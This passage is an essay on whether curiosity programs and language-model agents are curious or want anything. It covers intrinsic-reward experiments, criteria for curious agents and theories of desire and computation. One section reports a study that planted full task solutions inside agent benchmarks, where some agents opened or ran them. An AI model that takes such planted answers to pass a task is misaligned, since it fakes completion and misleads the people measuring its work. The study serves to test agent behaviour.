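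In one experiment, programs had to map an unknown landscape by choosing where to take measurements. Noise covered the landscape in a checkerboard pattern, making readings from some squares unreliable. Programs trained to seek surprise went to the noisy squares. Their reward rose during training while their maps got worse, and their final maps were worse than those of a program that chose its measurements at random.

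The team then used the code-breaking game Mastermind, in which a player guesses a row of coloured pegs and learns how many are right. Seeking surprise worked almost perfectly in the ordinary game. In a second version, one colour made the feedback unreliable, and seeking surprise again did worse than guessing at random. Programs rewarded for learning progress did well in both versions.

This largely explains why a reward that fails in the three-channel example did so well in video games, where chance usually plays a small part. Success in a game is therefore weak evidence of how the same program would cope with weather, traffic and other people.

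To tell what a program can learn, researchers have also trained groups of predictors and rewarded the agent for finding things they disagree about. After enough training on static, the predictors all predict the same average, so the agent is no longer rewarded for watching it. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026), a working draft without experiments, proposes subtracting penalties for looking, acting and computing from the reward for learning progress. Such an agent might leave a learnable puzzle alone because solving it would take too much energy.

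Another system, OMNI, uses a language model to judge what a person would find interesting. In a way this returns to Lenat's approach, except that the human standards come from a huge quantity of text instead of one man's rules. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that it works in practice but doubt that it will work everywhere, because a program may learn nothing from something that teaches a person something new.

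### Five conditions for a curious agent

Language models can also do the exploring. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and a language-model agent connects one to tools such as a command line, so that it can act and read the results. Developers often describe these agents as exploring or curious. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, think that most of them have not earned the description. Schmidhuber is one of the co-authors, and they draw their standard from the tradition that he started. They set out five conditions:

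1. The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions partly for what it expects to learn from them.
4. What it learns outlasts the context window, the limited amount of text that a language model can take in at once.
5. It decides for itself what to investigate.

An agent that meets the first four is curious about a subject someone else has given it. It needs the fifth only for open-ended curiosity, in which it also comes up with the questions.

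They conclude that current agents sample rather than investigate. While an agent is working, the parameters of its language model stay fixed. The model turns the text so far into probabilities for what comes next, and the agent picks from them. Developers can make it pick less likely options more often, or run it a hundred times and keep the best result. This makes its behaviour more varied but does not necessarily improve the model's predictions about the world.

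One example is an agent studying a new material. An agent that works by sampling would generate many hypotheses, test them in no particular order and add the failures to its notes. A curious agent would work out what each hypothesis predicts and run the experiment most likely to distinguish between the hypotheses.

Several well-known systems fall short of curiosity. Voyager saves pieces of code that worked and reuses them in similar tasks, but it doesn't choose actions to improve a prediction. AlphaEvolve searches for better programs, but people decide what counts as better. AutoDiscovery comes closer. It measures how much an experiment on real data changes a language model's belief in a hypothesis and uses the size of that change to guide its search, though people still supply the data.

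These judgements rest on the systems' published designs, which is fair when a design has separate parts that anyone can inspect. It is harder to say what a large language model does internally. Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity in such a system, not that it has none.

### A bonus for surprising oneself

One method they criticize is Curiosity-Driven Exploration (*CDE*), which Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) proposed for language models that learn mathematics by reinforcement learning. The usual reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. Models trained this way tend to settle early on a few ways of answering and stop trying others.

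Dai and colleagues added a bonus for answers that the model itself found unlikely. For an answer of T tokens (words or parts of words), the bonus before scaling is

B = −(1/T) × the sum of the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities.

B is about 0.11 if the model gave every token a probability of 0.9, and about 0.69 if it gave every token a probability of 0.5. A cap keeps the bonus below a set fraction of the ordinary reward, so the model can't get a high reward by writing strange nonsense. Unusual correct answers therefore get the most reward and confident wrong answers the least.

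They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with and without the bonus. Its average score on four sets of mathematics problems was 50.6 with the bonus and 48.2 without it. On the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, it scored 23.3% with the bonus and 20.8% without it, a difference of less than one problem out of 30. The model trained with the bonus also stayed better calibrated, while the one trained without it gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

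The bonus helped only when the researchers reduced it during training. When they left it at full strength, the model's average score was 48.2, the same as with no bonus. Functional curiosity fades because the system has learned something, but here much of the fading came from a schedule the researchers set.

Amayuelas and colleagues object that the bonus measures the model's surprise at its own words, so it fails their first condition. A person who says something unexpected has not necessarily found anything out. The objection is a good one for this bonus but applies less clearly to a second method in the same paper, in which several copies of a predictor estimate whether a partial answer will turn out to be right, and the model earns a bonus where they disagree. An outside checker decides which answers are right, so these predictors at least predict something other than the model's own words.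 Their disagreement also shrank by itself during training. With 16 predictors, the average score rose from 46.5 to 48.6. But developers use both bonuses only during training, and the finished model answers questions without them.

### Theories about seeds and water

Amayuelas and colleagues are more impressed by a 2025 system, which they say shows how to meet the first four conditions. In *WorldLLM*, Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025) put it in a simple text game that gives no score. A player can water a seed to grow a plant, feed the plant to a small herbivore to make it grow, and feed two plants to a large herbivore.

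The system has three parts. A language model called the Statistician predicts what will happen after each action. Another, called the Scientist, writes theories about the game in plain English, and the system usually keeps the ones that improve the Statistician's predictions. The third part, the Experimenter, plays the game and earns a reward for finding events that the current theories predict badly. The Scientist then has to revise the theories to account for those events.

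Levy and colleagues compared several rewards for the Experimenter and scored how well the system predicted different events throughout training. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the theories were no help. For growing a plant, the system scored 0.34 when the Experimenter acted at random, 0.62 when it was rewarded for prediction error, and −0.07 when it was rewarded for learning progress. The negative score means that the theories made the predictions slightly worse.

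The opposite happened with the three channels. This game contained no static to get stuck on, and its most complicated events were also the hardest for a language model to predict, so rewarding prediction error led the Experimenter to those events. Learning progress was hard to estimate from single events, as it would be with the wobbling errors described earlier, and the Experimenter rewarded for it spent most of its time just walking up to objects. It did better (0.42) when the researchers sorted the events into types and measured progress on each type. Levy and colleagues don't expect difficulty and importance to match so conveniently in more complex worlds.

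The theories were rather shallow. When the researchers changed the wording of the game but not its rules, the system could no longer predict any of the growing events. Many of the theories included examples copied from the original game in places where a person would have written a general rule such as "plants need water".

The Experimenter is also a small neural network. Only the Statistician and the Scientist use language models, and neither model chooses where to look, so if anything here is functionally curious, it is the whole system.

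### Walking past the answer

Most agents in use have no such arrangement. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested what these agents do when they come across something unexpected. The researchers took three collections of tasks for language-model agents and planted the full solution to each task where the agent was likely to see it. They measured how often agents came across the solution and how often they did anything with it, such as opening the file.

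Researchers added a command to AppWorld, a collection of everyday tasks such as managing messages and calendars, with a description that read "returns the complete solution to this task". The model gpt-oss-120b saw the description in 97.5% of its attempts and used the command in 0.5%. Agents used the solution more often in Terminal-Bench, where they work at a command line and the solution was in a file. Three models found the file in 79–81% of attempts and opened or ran it in 37–50%.

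Those figures are shares of all attempts, including those in which the agent never saw the file. When the agent did see it, gpt-oss-120b used it 46% of the time and the other two models about 63%. Engländer and colleagues write that agents ignore discovered solutions in most trials, which fits the AppWorld results very well but is too strong for those other two models on Terminal-Bench.

An agent might leave the file alone because it suspects a trap or thinks that using the file would be cheating. To check, the team had another language model read what the agents wrote in the steps after they saw the solution, and found no case of suspicion. In the Terminal-Bench attempts where gpt-oss-120b left the file alone, 5% of its written reasoning stated a preference for working out its own answer. Half never mentioned the file, and most of the rest mentioned it and carried on. This evidence is limited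 because the written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced the agent.

The file's name made little difference. In SWE-Bench, a collection of programming tasks, agents opened a file called SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md in only 7% of attempts.

Other changes did help. When gpt-oss-120b had more room to reason before acting, its use of the planted file in Terminal-Bench rose from 11% to 37%. The 37% was with an instruction to investigate every file, and with a plain prompt the figure was 23%. A message asking the agent to reflect, sent when it found the file, raised its use to 53%. In SWE-Bench, agents given a special tool for editing files completed more tasks but looked at the planted solution less often, perhaps because they went straight to editing.

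The team also tried three methods of training the habit of noticing, and none worked. Models trained on a narrow set of tasks noticed less than models trained on a broader set. This makes sense if training mostly shows an agent cases where everything goes as expected, because the agent then has little chance to learn what to do with a surprise.

The experiments leave open whether agents have functional curiosity. A planted solution is useful, so an agent that opened it might have done so only to finish the task. The agents lacked a more basic kind of curious behaviour, the habit of looking into something odd that might matter. The models were not the strongest available in 2026, and the large effect of extra reasoning suggests that stronger ones might do better.

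### Learning inside the context window

The best reply to Amayuelas and colleagues is that a language model can learn without any change to its settings. If its context window contains several examples of a new pattern, it often continues the pattern correctly. Researchers call this in-context learning. An agent's context fills with the results of its actions, so what it observes may well improve its predictions.

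Amayuelas and colleagues accept much of this reply. They agree that in-context learning can meet their first two conditions, with some limitations, but say that the model itself stays the same and only its input changes.

That last point is weaker than it seems. The table of rules in Turing's universal machine never changes either, yet the machine can run a program that learns, because it stores what the program learns on the tape. Likewise, a robot's processor stays the same while the robot learns about a box. We should judge whether the whole system, including its tape or its context, ends up predicting better. Amayuelas and colleagues seem to agree, since they allow an agent's predictions to be anywhere in the system.

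Their case then rests on the third and fourth conditions. They point out that an agent loses whatever it has learned in context when the text drops out of the window. Lasting memory makes curiosity far more useful, and lacking it would certainly limit a scientist, but functional curiosity doesn't require it. A person with severe amnesia might forget an answer within minutes, and we wouldn't conclude that they hadn't been curious when they asked.

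The third condition, which is harder to get around, is that a curious agent has to choose some of its actions because of what it will learn from them. An agent whose predictions improve as it works might be learning by accident, as a commuter learns the adverts on a train.

Elmoznino and colleagues tested whether in-context learning could supply the reward for making informative choices. They trained a network to predict what comes next in a sequence and then froze it. They measured an observation's value by comparing the network's later predictions with and without it in context. They used the difference as the reward to train a second network, which chose the actions. In the landscape task and in Mastermind, the second network learned to make informative choices and did about as well as one trained directly on the task.

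They also proved that if actions change the situation in which later actions take place, no reward of this kind can match information gain in every case. This limit applies to an agent that edits files, because each edit changes what it will find next. The method works when the result of each action depends only on the action and on fixed hidden facts, as in Mastermind, where guesses don't alter the code. The experiments used small networks built for the purpose, so they show that in-context learning can be part of a curious system, but not that any language-model agent is curious.

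Amayuelas and colleagues suggest behavioural tests for agents that are hard to inspect. In one test, the agent chooses between two actions that are about equally useful for its task, but one would teach it more. A curious agent should prefer the more informative action, and that preference should disappear when researchers remove whatever signal rewards learning.

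## Does a program that seeks information want to know anything?

If an agent passed the test that Amayuelas and colleagues proposed and kept choosing the more informative of two equally useful actions, that would be good evidence of curious behaviour and some evidence of functional curiosity. Whether the agent wants to know anything depends on what wanting is, and philosophers disagree about that even for people.

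### Four theories of wanting

Someone who wants to know whether it is raining will usually go to the window. They will be pleased to find out and annoyed if the blind is stuck, and they will keep thinking about the weather. Most theories of desire treat one effect like these as essential and the rest as effects that usually accompany it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory defines desire in terms of action. In its simplest form, to want something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This definition is too broad, because people who stutter are disposed to stutter but don't want to. Many philosophers therefore add belief to the definition, so that to want something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about. For example, a person who wants to see outside but finds the blind stuck will try the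 door if they believe they can see out that way.

According to a second theory, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleased when it seems to have happened and displeased when it seems not to have. Galen Strawson supports this theory by imagining creatures that can feel but have never been able to act. They would still seem to want the things that would please them.

T. M. Scanlon describes a kind of desire that consists in attention. A person with this desire keeps thinking of something in a favourable light and keeps noticing whatever seems to count in favour of it. This may be too narrow for curiosity, because a curious person notices anything that bears on the answer, not just reasons for wanting to know it.

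The theory of desire closest to a curiosity program comes from the philosopher Timothy Schroeder. His overview *Desire* (2006) lists action and pleasure as two of the main answers to what desire is. The third, which he defends, is that desires "open us to reward-based learning". If a dog wants biscuits, getting one strengthens whatever the dog did just before. On his theory, to want something is to use representations of it to drive this kind of learning.

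Schroeder thinks that the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system processes rewards and that pleasure is one of its effects. Carolyn Morillo, another philosopher, thinks that the system's activity is itself pleasure. Some evidence favours Schroeder, since rats that have lost the system can apparently still enjoy tastes. If he is right, reward and pleasure are different things even in animals, and the number called a program's reward need not be a pleasure either.

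### From a thermostat to a person

The table applies the four theories to a thermostat, a simple web crawler, an agent trained on learning progress and a person. It uses the version of the action theory that includes belief.

| | Thermostat | Web crawler | Learning-progress agent | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | No | Barely | Yes, if it predicts what its actions will teach it | Yes |
| Pleasure | No | No | Only if it feels its reward | Yes |
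| Attention | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Reward learning | No | No | Yes, during training | Yes |

A thermostat is disposed to bring the room to 20 degrees, so on the simplest action theory it wants the room at 20 degrees. Most people would reject the theory for that reason. If the theory also requires acting on beliefs, the thermostat no longer qualifies, because it has only one response and will keep signalling to a broken boiler forever. Even if it did want something, it would want warmth rather than knowledge, since it measures the temperature all day but does nothing to improve its measurements.

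A web crawler seeks information. We could loosely call its list of addresses a set of beliefs about where pages are, and it might retry an address that failed. But nothing it fetches counts as a reward, and no link seems to it worth following.

The agent fits theories of desire much better. If it can predict what each action will teach it and chooses on that basis, it comes close to acting on beliefs. It also keeps returning to a puzzle while it is learning, which looks like attention, though giving one channel a higher number is hardly the same as seeing a reason to watch it. The agent fits Schroeder's theory best, because its reward represents a fall in its own prediction error and strengthens the actions that led to the reward.

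Developers often stop an agent's learning when training ends. The agent may go on exploring as before, but Schroeder's theory oddly implies that it no longer has the desire, because nothing is rewarding it for learning.

Schroeder's theory is also the hardest of the four to believe before looking at any neuroscience. Under it, a creature can want sunny days even if it doesn't enjoy them, mind clouds or do anything to cause sunshine, so long as sunshine drives its learning. Critics object that this isn't what anyone means by wanting. A defender can reply that science sometimes shows people were wrong about what a familiar thing is. But a program a few hundred lines long can learn from a reward, and someone who finds it absurd that such a program wants anything has a reason to doubt the theory.

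Other philosophers think that a creature has a desire if it has enough of the usual features, including action, pleasure and attention, rather than any single one. In one version of this view, a form of functionalism, a desire is an internal state that plays enough of the usual causal roles. The agent has some of these features and may lack others, particularly pleasure, and the theory sets no exact threshold. So a functionalist can't settle whether the agent wants to know anything just by pointing out that its reward makes it explore.

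### Wanting the answer to a question

Philosophers have traditionally described curiosity as a desire to know. Jonathan Kvanvig objected that small children and animals can be curious even though they have no concept of knowledge, which a desire to know would seem to require.

Whitcomb (2010), in *Curiosity was framed*, answers that curiosity is a desire whose content is a question. A child who is curious about a box has the question "What is in there?" in mind, and needs to think only about what the question is about. Knowledge satisfies the desire even if the child has never thought about knowledge, just as nourishment satisfies the hunger of an animal that has never thought about nourishment.

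Whitcomb argues that only knowledge satisfies curiosity. It sounds wrong to say "I know that the shop is open, but I'm curious: is it open?" Suppose you're curious whether your ticket in an enormous lottery will lose, and it will in fact lose. Because the odds are overwhelming, you could have a true and well-supported belief that it will lose, but you still wouldn't know, so you shouldn't treat the question as closed. You might sensibly stop thinking about it, but Whitcomb counts that as suspending an inquiry rather than finishing it.

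Learning progress doesn't distinguish between answering a question and giving up on it. In the three-channel example, the agent received no reward from either the predictable clock or the random static, although a person who stops watching the clock has an answer and one who stops watching the static has given up. To satisfy Whitcomb's account, a program would need some record of which questions it has answered, as well as a reward that drops to zero.

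The program would also need to know things, rather than merely register that it does. Whitcomb imagines a pill that makes hungry people feel nourished without nourishing them. Similarly, someone could alter a program's memory so that its error always reads zero, and it would stop exploring without having learned anything. Whether a program's correct predictions amount to knowledge depends partly on whether its symbols mean anything to it.

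Friedman (2024), in *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, also thinks that curiosity is about questions. You can believe that grass is green, but you can't be curious *that* grass is green, only whether it is, or what colour it is. She argues that an attitude to a question can't really be a set of attitudes to its possible answers, because someone with no concept of sulphur can understand the question "What is the earth's core made of?" without understanding the answer that it is made of sulphur.

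Some curiosity programs divide their confidence among a fixed list of outcomes. Such a program has an attitude to each answer on the list but can't wonder about anything missing from it. WorldLLM is less restricted because its theories are sentences, and it can write ones that nobody listed.

But understanding a question isn't enough either, since you can understand "What time does the lecture start?" and not care about the answer. According to Friedman, curiosity is "asking-like": it involves an interest in getting the answer, and it is odd to be curious when you already know it. Curiosity is also a state rather than an activity, so a person can stay curious about something for years without looking it up. A language model that prints a question has shown at most that it can form one. It would be better evidence of curiosity if the model kept the question open, took a chance to answer it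 when one came up, and then stopped asking.

### Doing without the question

Peter Carruthers, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, wants an account that covers simpler animals. In *Comparative Metacognition*, Carruthers and Williams (2019) argue that when animals search for information, they have a motive like curiosity and are asking questions about the world, such as where the food is. On their account, the animals needn't be thinking about their own ignorance.

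*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* explains how Carruthers thinks a question could arise without any thought about one's own mind. In one example, a chimpanzee hears the dominant male threaten a youngster. Groups of neurons that represent the possible winners compete in her brain, the group for the dominant male soon reaches a threshold, and she loses interest. If she instead hears the second-ranking male threaten the dominant one, the groups keep each other from reaching the threshold, so she becomes curious about who will win and watches. In a later version of his account, Carruthers adds a separate signal of ignorance that competes with these groups, because curiosity often starts too quickly to depend on those groups failing first.

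Some programs use the disagreement among a group of predictors as an agent's reward, and that disagreement acts as a signal of ignorance. The signal doesn't by itself give the agent a question, because nothing in the reward has to represent "who" or "where".

*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* explains curiosity without attributing a question to the creature. It proposes that the signal of ignorance directly triggers urges to attend, approach, sniff or handle. The creature anticipates the results of those actions and finds the prospect attractive, and learning is then rewarding. One reason to prefer this account is that learning comes in degrees. A young rat exploring a maze loses interest gradually, whereas a simple question is either answered or not.

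This is the account a program could most easily meet. The learning-progress agent's reward for the puzzle shrank gradually too, and an agent with a model of its world can anticipate where its actions will lead. The theory requires those prospects to seem good to the creature, but it explains this mainly by their role in decisions. Someone curious about a bear, for example, weighs watching it against running away. A program can weigh one number against another. But if "seeming good" requires feeling, the theory is no easier for a program to meet than the pleasure theory of desire.

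The old view of curiosity as a desire to know, defended recently by Haziza (2022) among others, may be defensible for programs too. The usual objection is that it would require rats and bees to represent their own states of knowledge, which is too much to expect of them. A learning-progress agent continuously measures how well it predicts, so in one respect it comes closer than a bee to representing what it knows. But this doesn't show that it has the concept of knowing, just as a fuel gauge doesn't show that a car has the concept of fuel.

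### For its own sake

A person who looks up train times usually wants to know them only because they believe the times will help them catch a train. Philosophers call this desire to know the times instrumental, and they call a desire intrinsic if it is for something at least partly for its own sake. An agent told to find a key may open every box in a building, but if it opens them only because the key might be inside, it isn't functionally curious and will stop when it finds the key.

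Designers' motives obscure whether an agent seeks novelty only as a means to something else. Burda and colleagues used a novelty reward to get an agent further in *Montezuma's Revenge*, so for them novelty was a means. But novelty increased the agent's total reward directly, whether or not it led to points. The clearest test is to remove the other reward. In their large study, agents rewarded only for curiosity still explored.

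A subtler difference between such agents and people is that people can want the answer to a particular question. Someone who can't remember an actor's name wants that name, and an equally interesting fact about volcanoes wouldn't satisfy them. A learning-progress agent would leave a puzzle as soon as it expected slightly more progress from another channel. If it wants anything for its own sake, it wants to learn, and the answer to the puzzle matters to it only as one case of learning. In Berlyne's terms, this is closer to diversive curiosity than to specific curiosity. A designer could probably change this by rewarding the agent for finishing what it starts, not just for progress.

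### Is the motive the machine's own?

Even if a program does have a motive, a common objection is that the motive belongs to whoever wrote the program. The best-known source of this objection is a remark Ada Lovelace made in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine has "no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing quoted the remark in his 1950 article *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*.

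Turing replied that machines often surprised him, because people don't see all the consequences of what they have set up. He admitted that a critic could attribute the surprise to him rather than the machine. In a more substantial reply, he suggested that instead of writing a program that imitates an adult mind, we could write one that imitates a child's and then educate it, partly by rewards and punishments. Its teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside it. The rules governing how it learned could stay fixed while much else changed, and he compared them to the Constitution of the United States.

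The programmer of a learning-progress agent writes the rule that rewards progress, but the agent's interest in a particular puzzle comes from what it has seen and managed to learn. This answers part of the objection, though the drive to learn is still the programmer's work.

In *Computers Are Not Curious*, Nickl interviewed the philosopher Hans-Johann Glock, who emphasizes goals. Glock says that computers are not curious, whereas people look for information they need or find interesting. He says a truly intelligent system would have to perceive the world, move about in it and pursue its own goals. He added that even a curious AI system could not yet find its own information. This is no longer true, since agents now search files and run experiments. But he meant all this as a description of the machines of the time. He sees no philosophical reason why a future system could not set its own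 goals, and he thinks it makes no basic difference whether a mind evolved biologically or technologically.

Glock's last point is the best answer to the objection. Natural selection gave people their curiosity, presumably because ancestors who explored tended to leave more descendants, and parents and schools then shaped it. If a motive had to originate with the creature that has it, a baby staring at a box would have no motive of its own.

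Breeders deliberately produced dogs that love to fetch, but the dogs themselves want the stick. A machine's wants could likewise be its own, even though a programmer has plans for it and evolution has no intentions. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that what makes us persons is having desires about our own desires, as when someone wishes they weren't so nosy. Curiosity programs generally don't have these, but neither do babies, so this requirement seems to be about being a person rather than about wanting.

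An agent can also have a motive that nobody wrote. In 2009 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto published experiments with simulated animals on a small grid with two boxes. They scored each animal by how much it ate, but the animals learned from a separate reward. A computer tried many possible rewards to see which produced the best-fed animals. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first half of an animal's life. The best reward still gave the animals points for opening the boxes, so they were already good at it when the food arrived.

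Here opening boxes served the goal of the search that picked the reward, but the young animals got no food from opening them. Similarly, human curiosity may exist because it helped our ancestors survive, even though a child opening a box isn't thinking about survival.

In 2020, Ferran Alet and colleagues used a computer to search for curiosity programs. It combined parts such as neural networks into tens of thousands of small programs, each producing an intrinsic reward, to find the ones that made an agent explore a simple grid most thoroughly. Two of the best were new designs, and they did about as well as curiosity programs written by people, even in quite different tasks such as landing a simulated spacecraft.

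A defender of Lovelace can rightly say that people still chose the parts and the score. But "the programmer put it there" now means only that a programmer set up the conditions under which it appeared, as parents also do with their children.

### Thirty hours on an island

A later experiment also removed the score. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave a coding assistant, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, control of a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent, which they called Eko, had no task and no reward. Its context and the island were reset every hour, but it could keep notes in files that survived the resets. They ran it 13 times for 30 hours.

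The agents built towers, made patterns from cubes and invented versions of bowling and basketball. They set themselves arbitrary goals, such as reaching a height of 30 units. One agent asked whether a block thrown in mid-jump would inherit the agent's upward speed, compared throws from the air and from the ground, and wrote down the result. Six agents discovered this technique, which the researchers hadn't known their simulator allowed. When the researchers erased it from one agent's notes, that agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to throw a block onto the highest point.

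The island is a good answer to Lovelace, since nobody could have ordered the agents to use a trick that nobody knew. It is a less complete answer to Glock, because in these 13 runs a file described Eko as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring, so the agents may have been following an instruction to act curious. Five more agents ran without that file and with a shorter prompt, which is a fairer test, but their language model had still learned from a huge amount of human writing, much of it by and about people who explore and play. The system also prompted an agent to continue whenever it stopped. Sometimes an agent replied with a single full stop and did nothing, which is often described in the transcripts as resting.

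Cloos and colleagues conclude that the agents play, learn from their play and demonstrate curiosity. They base this on the agents' behaviour and say they have not identified the mechanisms behind it. Whether these agents want anything depends on the theory of desire. Eko fits the action theory well, perhaps better than a learning-progress agent does, because it writes down what it expects to work and then tries it. It fits Schroeder's theory poorly, because it receives no reward and all its learning is in its notes, while its language model never changes.

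The notes also contain mistakes. One agent decided that the ring flew further than other objects because it was aerodynamic, but the simulator has no air, and the agent had compared unlike measurements. If it was curious about the ring, on Whitcomb's account its curiosity was never satisfied, even though it had an answer.

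## Is the brain a computer, and in what sense?

The argument from the brain starts from the premise that people want to know things, which nobody seriously doubts. Its second premise is that the brain processes behind curiosity are computational. Whether they are depends on what it means to compute.

Searle (2002), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, the text of an address from 1990, separates three questions that people often run together:

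- Is the brain a digital computer?
- Is the mind a computer program?
- Can a digital computer simulate what the brain does?

He readily answers yes to the third question. A computer can simulate anything that can be described precisely enough as a series of steps, so it can simulate a brain in the same sense that it simulates the weather. He answers no to the second question because of the Chinese Room argument. The first question is close to the second premise, and he thinks it has no clear meaning. He compares it to asking whether the brain is an abacus or a book.

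Searle also complains that people who call the brain a computer tend to assume the only alternative is to believe in immortal souls. The Slashdot comment seems to assume this, but someone can hold that the brain is entirely physical and still doubt that it computes.

### A word processor in the wall

Turing's definition requires symbols but doesn't specify what they are made of. In one circuit, a 0 might be 4 volts and a 1 might be 7. Philosophers have imagined computers built from water pipes, trained pigeons, or cats, mice and cheese. Defenders of the computational view welcome this, since it means silicon might do what neurons do.

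Searle thinks people who call the brain a computer should worry that a computer can be made of anything. A carburettor can be made of brass or steel, but not of just any material, because it has to produce a particular physical effect. A computer only needs states that someone can label with 0s and 1s, and someone can label the states of anything this way. Searle supposes that some pattern in the movements of the molecules in the wall behind him has the same structure as WordStar, an early word processor. If having the right structure is enough to run a program, then the wall is running WordStar, and a big enough wall is running every program, including any that the brain runs.

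Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher who had earlier helped to invent functionalism, gave a more careful version in 1988. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through it in detail. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a table giving the state that follows each one. Take an automaton with two states, where A leads to B and B leads to A. To find it in a rock:

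1. Choose a period, say from 12:00 to 12:07, and divide it into seven minutes.
2. Assume that the rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, since its surroundings keep affecting it. Call the states it passes through in the first minute s1, those in the second minute s2, and so on.
3. Label s1, s3, s5 and s7 "A", and label s2, s4 and s6 "B".

The rock now goes through the states ABABABA, as the automaton should. The last row of the table below adds a second automaton, which cycles through X, Y and Z.

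| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| Two-state automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| Three-state automaton | X | Y | Z | X | Y | Z | X |

The rock went through the same states for both automata. The same method works for any automaton that takes no input, so the match between rock and automaton comes entirely from how we label the rock's states.

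If computing means this, the second premise is true, but it is just as true of rocks. Under the fourth premise, whatever runs the processes behind curiosity is curious, so the rock would also be curious for seven minutes.

Putnam made a weaker claim about automata with inputs and outputs, since most rocks don't respond to inputs in the right way. He argued that anything that produces the same outputs as an automaton for the same inputs implements that automaton. If one machine always prints 0, and another checks whether each number it receives is prime but then prints 0 anyway, the first implements the second on Putnam's view. This claim would be just as damaging to the argument as the stronger one, because it would erase the difference between curious behaviour and functional curiosity. If two agents behaved alike, it would make no sense to say that only one had an internal state driving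 it to explore.

### What the rock would have done

*Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* lists twelve philosophers who have replied to arguments like these. According to the paper, they generally accept that unrestricted labelling would ruin the computational theory of mind, so they restrict what counts as implementation, the relation between an abstract program and the physical system that runs it.

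Chalmers objects that Putnam matched only one run of the automaton. An automaton's table also covers what would have happened in other circumstances. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state with no label. In a real implementation, being in a state labelled A has to cause the system to enter a state labelled B, however it got into A. The same goes for every row of the table, including rows that are never used.

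This rules out the rock as Putnam described it. But Chalmers admits that a rock would implement every automaton that has no input if it had a part that reliably runs through a sequence of states, like a clock, and a part that stays wherever someone sets it, like a dial. He concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, because they follow a fixed path, whereas a person would have acted differently if the world had been different.

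Inputs make the path branch, but they don't rule out contrived labelings. If the machine that always prints 0 also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, someone can label its states so that it counts as the prime-checking machine. Chalmers therefore requires the automaton's state to consist of many parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and its next state can depend on the other parts.

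Cheating now requires an enormous system, because every region has to store a record of all the others. With three regions, the system triples in size at each step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers counts these hypothetical systems as an unsolved problem for his definition, but no actual rock or wall is built this way.

Searle had foreseen that a tighter definition of computation might rule out his example of a wall running WordStar. His deeper objection is that physical states count as symbols only if someone treats them that way, just as a chair-shaped rock is a chair only if someone sits on it. Chalmers replies that we choose which of a system's computations to describe, but not whether the description is true. He seems right, since we can similarly choose between a street map and a railway map, but not whether a railway line connects two stations.

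Feeling is harder to explain as computation. In *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*, Bishop (2020) asks us to suppose that a robot has conscious experiences because of the program it runs, and that we record everything its sensors receive over some period. Once we know the inputs, the program's branching table reduces to a single list of states. A car's digital milometer, which counts the miles travelled, can step through the same list if we label each reading as one of those states. If passing through the states were enough to produce the experience, the milometer would have it too.

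The obvious reply is that the milometer would have gone through the same readings whatever the inputs had been. Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* had already responded to this reply in 2002. The reply works well for functional curiosity, which depends on what a system would do. A robot has functional curiosity only if it would have kept exploring had it not yet learned what was in the box, and this isn't true of a film of the robot. But it is much less clear why paths that a brain never takes should affect how it feels to wonder what is in the box.

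### Computers with a job to do

Even on Chalmers's definition, nearly everything implements some simple automaton. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls this view limited pancomputationalism. It is weaker than the claim that a wall runs WordStar, since a rock and a brain still run very different computations. But it gives us little reason to call brains computers while denying that rocks are.

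In 2024, Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini proposed a further restriction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they require every physical state with a given label to carry exactly as much information about the rest of the computation as the label does. Suppose a rock warms in the sun, and we label its temperatures of 10, 11, 12 and 13 degrees as 0, 1, 0 and 1. From a reading of 13 you can work out that this is the second 1, but from the label you can work out only that it is a 1, so the rock doesn't meet the requirement. In a working computer chip, small differences between the voltages that count as 1 should make no difference to what the program does next.

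In *Computing Mechanisms* (2007), Piccinini had approached the problem through biology. A heart is a mechanism whose function is to pump blood, whether or not anyone interprets it as a pump. Similarly, a computer is a mechanism whose function is to process something according to a rule. He calls what it processes a vehicle, which might be a string of digits or a changing voltage. The rule depends on differences between parts of the vehicle, not on what the vehicle is made of. Digestion doesn't count as computation, however orderly it is, because a stomach has to break down actual food rather than a pattern with the same structure.

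Piccinini's account also makes sense of errors in computation. If a faulty calculator prints 5 for 2 + 2, we could always find some other function that it has computed correctly. On his account, it has still made an error, because it has failed to do its job of adding.

The idea of biological function also helps with another of Searle's objections. A computer from a shop has a user who interprets its symbols, and Searle asks who the brain's user is. He suspects that theories of the brain as a computer implicitly rely on a homunculus, a little man in the head who reads the results. But if natural selection can give a heart its function without anyone using it as a pump, it could presumably give part of the brain the function of processing signals.

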